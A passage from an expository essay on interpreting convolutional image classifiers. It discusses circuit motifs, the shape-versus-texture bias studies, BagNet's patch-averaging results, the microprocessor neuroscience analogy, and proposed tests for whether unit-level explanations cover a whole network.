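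There might also be less work than the number of units suggests. Olah and colleagues found the same patterns of connection in many circuits, such as detecting two cases separately and then combining them, as the dog-head circuit does. They call these patterns motifs, a term from biology. Understanding a motif makes every circuit that contains it easier to understand, and Olah and colleagues think that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits.

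This is a reasonable research plan, but they say only that it seems possible, not that they have done it. The main difficulty is that small errors can accumulate. Suppose that a description of each of InceptionV1's 22 layers is right for 95% of images, that the errors are independent, and that any one error spoils the prediction. The combined description would be right for only 0.95²² of images, or about 32%. The real figure could be much higher if the network has redundancy, or lower if errors reinforce one another. The combined description therefore has to be tested directly, because the accuracy of the separate descriptions isn't enough to predict how well it works.

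### Cats with elephant skin

Experiments on whole networks have tested an existing general account of how these networks recognise objects. In this account, a network combines edges into shapes such as wheels and car windows, then combines those shapes into a car. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, call this the shape hypothesis. The rival texture hypothesis is that surface patterns matter more than an object's overall shape.

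To set the two against each other, they used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. One of the resulting images had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose a category. These are the shares of shape and texture answers among those that matched one or the other:

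| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The third row is the most relevant here because it covers the same network design in which Olah's group found a car unit that responds to windows above wheels. Both findings can be true, since the network may detect this arrangement and still give more weight to surface patterns when the two conflict. Olah and colleagues knew of this research and complained that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

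The preference for texture comes largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original images. A catalogue of units from the ordinary network would therefore be a poor guide to how the one trained on repainted images classifies objects.

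Geirhos and colleagues also used these networks as the first stage of Faster R-CNN. Mean average precision on PASCAL VOC rose from 70.7% with ordinary training to 74.0% with training on both ordinary and repainted images, and to 75.1% when a final round of training on ordinary images followed. They suggest that shape helps because a correct box follows an object's outline. However, training on repainted images alone gave 70.6%, no better than ordinary training, so a preference for shape is not enough to improve detection. That network was much worse at classifying ordinary photographs, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

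### Recognising objects from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, asked how far a network could get without combining distant parts of an image at all. They modified a ResNet-50 so that its last convolutional layer could see only small square patches. Their design, called BagNet, calculates how strongly each patch suggests each category and takes the average:

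score for a category = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

where e₁ is the evidence from the first patch, and so on for all N patches. The position of a patch makes no difference to the score. A picture of five loose wheels would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

With patches 17 pixels square, BagNet ranked the correct label in its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, which cover about 2% of a 224-pixel image, it did so for 87.6%. Some of the evidence it used came from outside the object. It often recognised the tench, a fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold the fish up.

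BagNet shows that a network can distinguish ImageNet's categories without using the arrangement of parts, such as the wheels and windows of a car. It doesn't show that ordinary networks work this way, so Brendel and Bethge looked for similarities. They scrambled photographs with a method that keeps local patterns but destroys the overall layout, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered patches of images, one at a time and then all together. For BagNet, the effect of covering the patches together equals the sum of their separate effects, as long as the patches are far enough apart. For VGG-16, the combined effect was closely correlated with this sum when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. The correlation was weaker in deeper, more accurate networks.

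This test is meant to detect units that need a combination of parts, like the invented car unit described earlier. Covering either the windows or the wheels lowers that unit's output from 1 to 0, so the separate losses add up to 2, but covering both lowers it by only 1. However, if the joint loss were half the sum in every photograph, the correlation between them would still be perfect. A high correlation therefore can't rule out that VGG-16 combines distant parts. The scrambled photographs are better evidence that it doesn't depend much on such combinations.

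### How later networks score

A more recent study, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), disputes that texture is the right word for what these networks rely on. It points out that the repainted images carried over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. Many of the textures for manufactured objects were pictures of the same object repeated many times, so an answer that counted as "texture" could have come from recognising a part such as a wheel or window. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

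Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduced texture. These are the percentages of the original accuracy that remained:

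| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Transformer trained with captions (CLIP) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

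They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training can greatly reduce this reliance. The second conclusion is well supported, because the two ResNet-50s have the same design and were tested on the same images. EfficientNet's low score in the second column shows that not every later network has improved.

The first conclusion is less secure, because the changes to the images were not equally severe. By the paper's measurements, a 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Shuffling may therefore have caused the larger loss partly because it removed more. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce features without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between tiles.

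The 27.6% also does not show that a basic ResNet-50 works differently from BagNet, because a BagNet that uses 33-pixel patches would probably perform worse too. The tiles in a 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so fewer than 3% of the possible patches lie entirely inside one tile, and nearly all the others would contain a seam.

The first column bears most directly on the arrangement of wheels and windows. A basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after a shuffle that can put the wheels above the windows, so it seems to recognise most objects without needing their parts in the right places. But people kept 96.5% of theirs, and they know where a car's wheels belong. A network that recognises a jumbled car may therefore still represent the arrangement, even though it doesn't need it for the task.

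These results are consistent with the network having wheel and window units, but they count against the claim that it must assemble the parts correctly before it can classify an image as a car. The standard description suggests this claim, and a diagram of the car circuit makes it easy to assume.

Measurements of units could connect the two kinds of evidence. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) describes one method that uses pairs of images with either the same shape or the same texture. A unit counts as a shape unit if its outputs are similar across pairs with the same shape, and as a texture unit if they are similar across pairs with the same texture. The method estimates what information a layer carries, not what the network's answers depend on. According to Burgert and colleagues, earlier studies found that deeper layers contain information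 about shape that networks don't consistently use when they classify images.

### A microprocessor with known workings

When researchers study an unfamiliar network, they can't compare their explanation with the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers. They used a simulation of all its 3,510 transistors and treated the start-up phases of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its "behaviours".

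"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested a simulated processor by removing each transistor in turn and checking whether three games still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 had no effect. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others. Removing a few of these stopped only Donkey Kong, but calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong, because they perform simple operations, such as adding two digits, that one game needed and another did not.

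Jonas and Kording next looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed. Some were much more active at certain brightness levels, much like neurons that respond to a particular stimulus. But they knew from the chip's design that the five examples they showed were not directly related to the pixel's brightness. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying signals. Some of these matched real signals in the chip, such as its clock, but didn't explain how the chip processed information.

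An electrical engineer would instead explain that the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to combine numbers held in registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. This explanation mostly leaves out individual transistors, yet it covers all of them because each level is built from the one below. None of the methods that Jonas and Kording tried recovered this hierarchy.

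The parallel with studies of units is uncomfortable. Researchers have also named units after what activates them, and have tested their importance by removing them. But there are several reasons not to carry the chip's result straight over to image networks:

- The start-up of a game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording say themselves that removing transistors could have been more informative if they had isolated a single function, such as one repeated calculation.
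- They studied three games, whereas researchers can test a unit on a million photographs and on images drawn to separate two explanations.
- A transistor's state depends on what the chip did earlier. In the image classifiers discussed here, a unit's activation depends only on the current image, so a preference is less likely to be a side effect of timing.
- Jonas and Kording applied each method separately. In the 2018 ablation study by Zhou's group, by contrast, what a unit responded to helped to predict which class would suffer from its removal.

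These replies make it plausible that the methods work better on networks than on the chip, but they don't show that the results together explain a network. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising from processors to brains, but they see little reason to assume that the methods they tested are more meaningful on brains.

The chip study also shows that having complete data about a system is not the same as understanding it. Jonas and Kording had every connection and the state of every transistor, and still needed the engineers' description to interpret them. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already made this point about artificial networks. Researchers know all of a network's connections, the activity of all its neurons, the rule that trained it and every example it was trained on. They still have to decide what statements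 would count as understanding the network, and whether they could reach them with far fewer measurements.

Researchers have not agreed on whether analysing individual neurons explains how convolutional networks detect objects. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field lacked consensus about what to study, which methods to use and how to judge results. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), which discusses language models rather than convolutional networks, still finds many intriguing results but little agreement on an overall framework.

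### From one kind of claim to the next

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose such a framework, drawing on the history of neuroscience. They argue that researchers often move from one kind of claim to another without the evidence that the second requires. Their framework has five principles, plus a preliminary one about measurement. Applied to InceptionV1's car unit, these lead to the following questions:

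| Principle | Question about the car unit |
|---|---|
| 0. Measurement | Would different images or a different method give the unit another name? |
| 1. Object of study | Is a single unit the right thing to study, or would a group or a direction explain more? |
| 2. Use | Do later layers use the unit's information about cars? |
| 3. Causal role | What operation does the unit perform, beyond being necessary for some answers? |
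| 4. Organisation | How do the wheel, window, car and later units depend on one another? |
| 5. Invariance | Which parts of the explanation survive in other conditions or in a retrained network? |

The third principle goes further than the distinction between information and use, and an experiment on zebra finches shows why. Temporarily silencing one area of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The immediate effect came from disturbing other areas, so it revealed little about what the silenced area normally does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the suspected operation in advance, then predicting which later activity should change and which should not. For the car unit, the prediction could be that swapping the positions of wheels and windows will reduce its output but repainting the car will not.

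The example for the fourth principle comes from mice that have to remember a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. It took both results to indicate that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. A comparable experiment on a network would remove two groups of car units separately and then together, while measuring the activity of the units they feed.

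Hu and colleagues think research on convolutional networks has repeated the history of neuroscience, first identifying selective units and then testing their causal effect. They conclude that neither selectivity nor causal effect alone determines how the whole computation is organised.

The fifth principle comes closest to a rule for when a finding extends beyond the cases studied. It is that researchers should vary the conditions and see what stays the same, even if that means giving up their original object of study. For example, sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same activations may learn different features, but the features as a group may still occupy much the same set of directions. The set of directions would then support a general claim better than any single feature.

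This advice is useful, but it mainly concerns moving from one kind of claim to another, such as from "the unit carries this information" to "the network uses it". It doesn't cover how many units researchers have to explain before they can draw conclusions about the rest. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* also bases its argument on earlier studies and includes no experiment showing that researchers who follow its principles reach better explanations.

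### Testing an explanation of the whole

Random sampling is the simplest way to generalise from some units to all. If researchers pick 60 units at random and can explain 18 of them, they can estimate with 95% confidence that between about 18% and 42% of all units can be explained by the same standard. Even if they explain all 60, about 5% of all units could still be inexplicable, or about 500 units in InceptionV1. The sample should include enough units from each part of the network, since Olah's figures suggest that early layers are much easier to explain than later ones.

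Several studies described earlier chose units at random, including the 128 whose formulas Mu and Andreas read, so their results are better evidence about a typical unit than the car and dog-head circuits are. But a random sample gives all units equal weight, and a network may depend heavily on a few that are hard to explain. It also doesn't show how the explained units work together.

Another test is to predict the network's mistakes on new images. An explanation based on windows and wheels implies that the network should find a car harder to recognise when its wheels are hidden, but should still recognise a car with elephant skin. Someone who doesn't know the network's answers should make the predictions, which should be more accurate than a simple rule such as expecting mistakes on blurred photographs. In an example from Brendel and Bethge, BagNet and VGG-16 both labelled a photograph of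 a cleaver "Granny Smith". The error makes sense given the patches that most influenced BagNet, which showed pieces of green cucumber with edges like an apple's. However, Brendel and Bethge found this explanation after the mistake, which is much easier than predicting it.

The most demanding test of a unit's written description is to replace the unit with it. One standard Jonas and Kording describe for understanding part of a system is knowing its inputs, operation and outputs well enough to substitute a synthetic part. In a network, researchers could calculate each unit's activation from its description, substitute those values for the real ones, and run the later layers on them. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums of concepts could supply the values, since they already predict a number for every image. The hand-written curve detectors come close to this standard for one family of units,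 but their published comparison used drawn curves.

Researchers would have to replace all the units in a layer together, because a redundant network may hardly notice the loss of one. They would also need a baseline in which every unit outputs its average value regardless of the image. A suitable score would be

accuracy kept = (A_described − A_average) / (A_original − A_average)

where each A is the network's accuracy with that version of the layer. Suppose the original network is right for 70% of photographs, the version with averages for 1% and the version with descriptions for 45%. The descriptions then keep 44/69, or about 64%, of the accuracy that depends on the layer.

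A high score on ordinary photographs would still not be enough, as BagNet demonstrates. Geirhos and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a BagNet that used 33-pixel patches, both trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and allowed five guesses:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BagNet | BagNet as a share of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 92.9% | 86.4% | 93% |
| Repainted photographs | 16.4% | 4.2% | 26% |

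Based on the first row alone, "it averages evidence from small patches" would seem to explain ResNet-50 almost completely. The second row shows that ResNet-50 can also do something that BagNet can't, although neither does well. Replacement tests therefore need images on which rival explanations predict different answers, and should compare the answers for each image as well as overall accuracy. For object detectors, they should also compare the predicted boxes, since a description could preserve the label "car" but not the location of each car.
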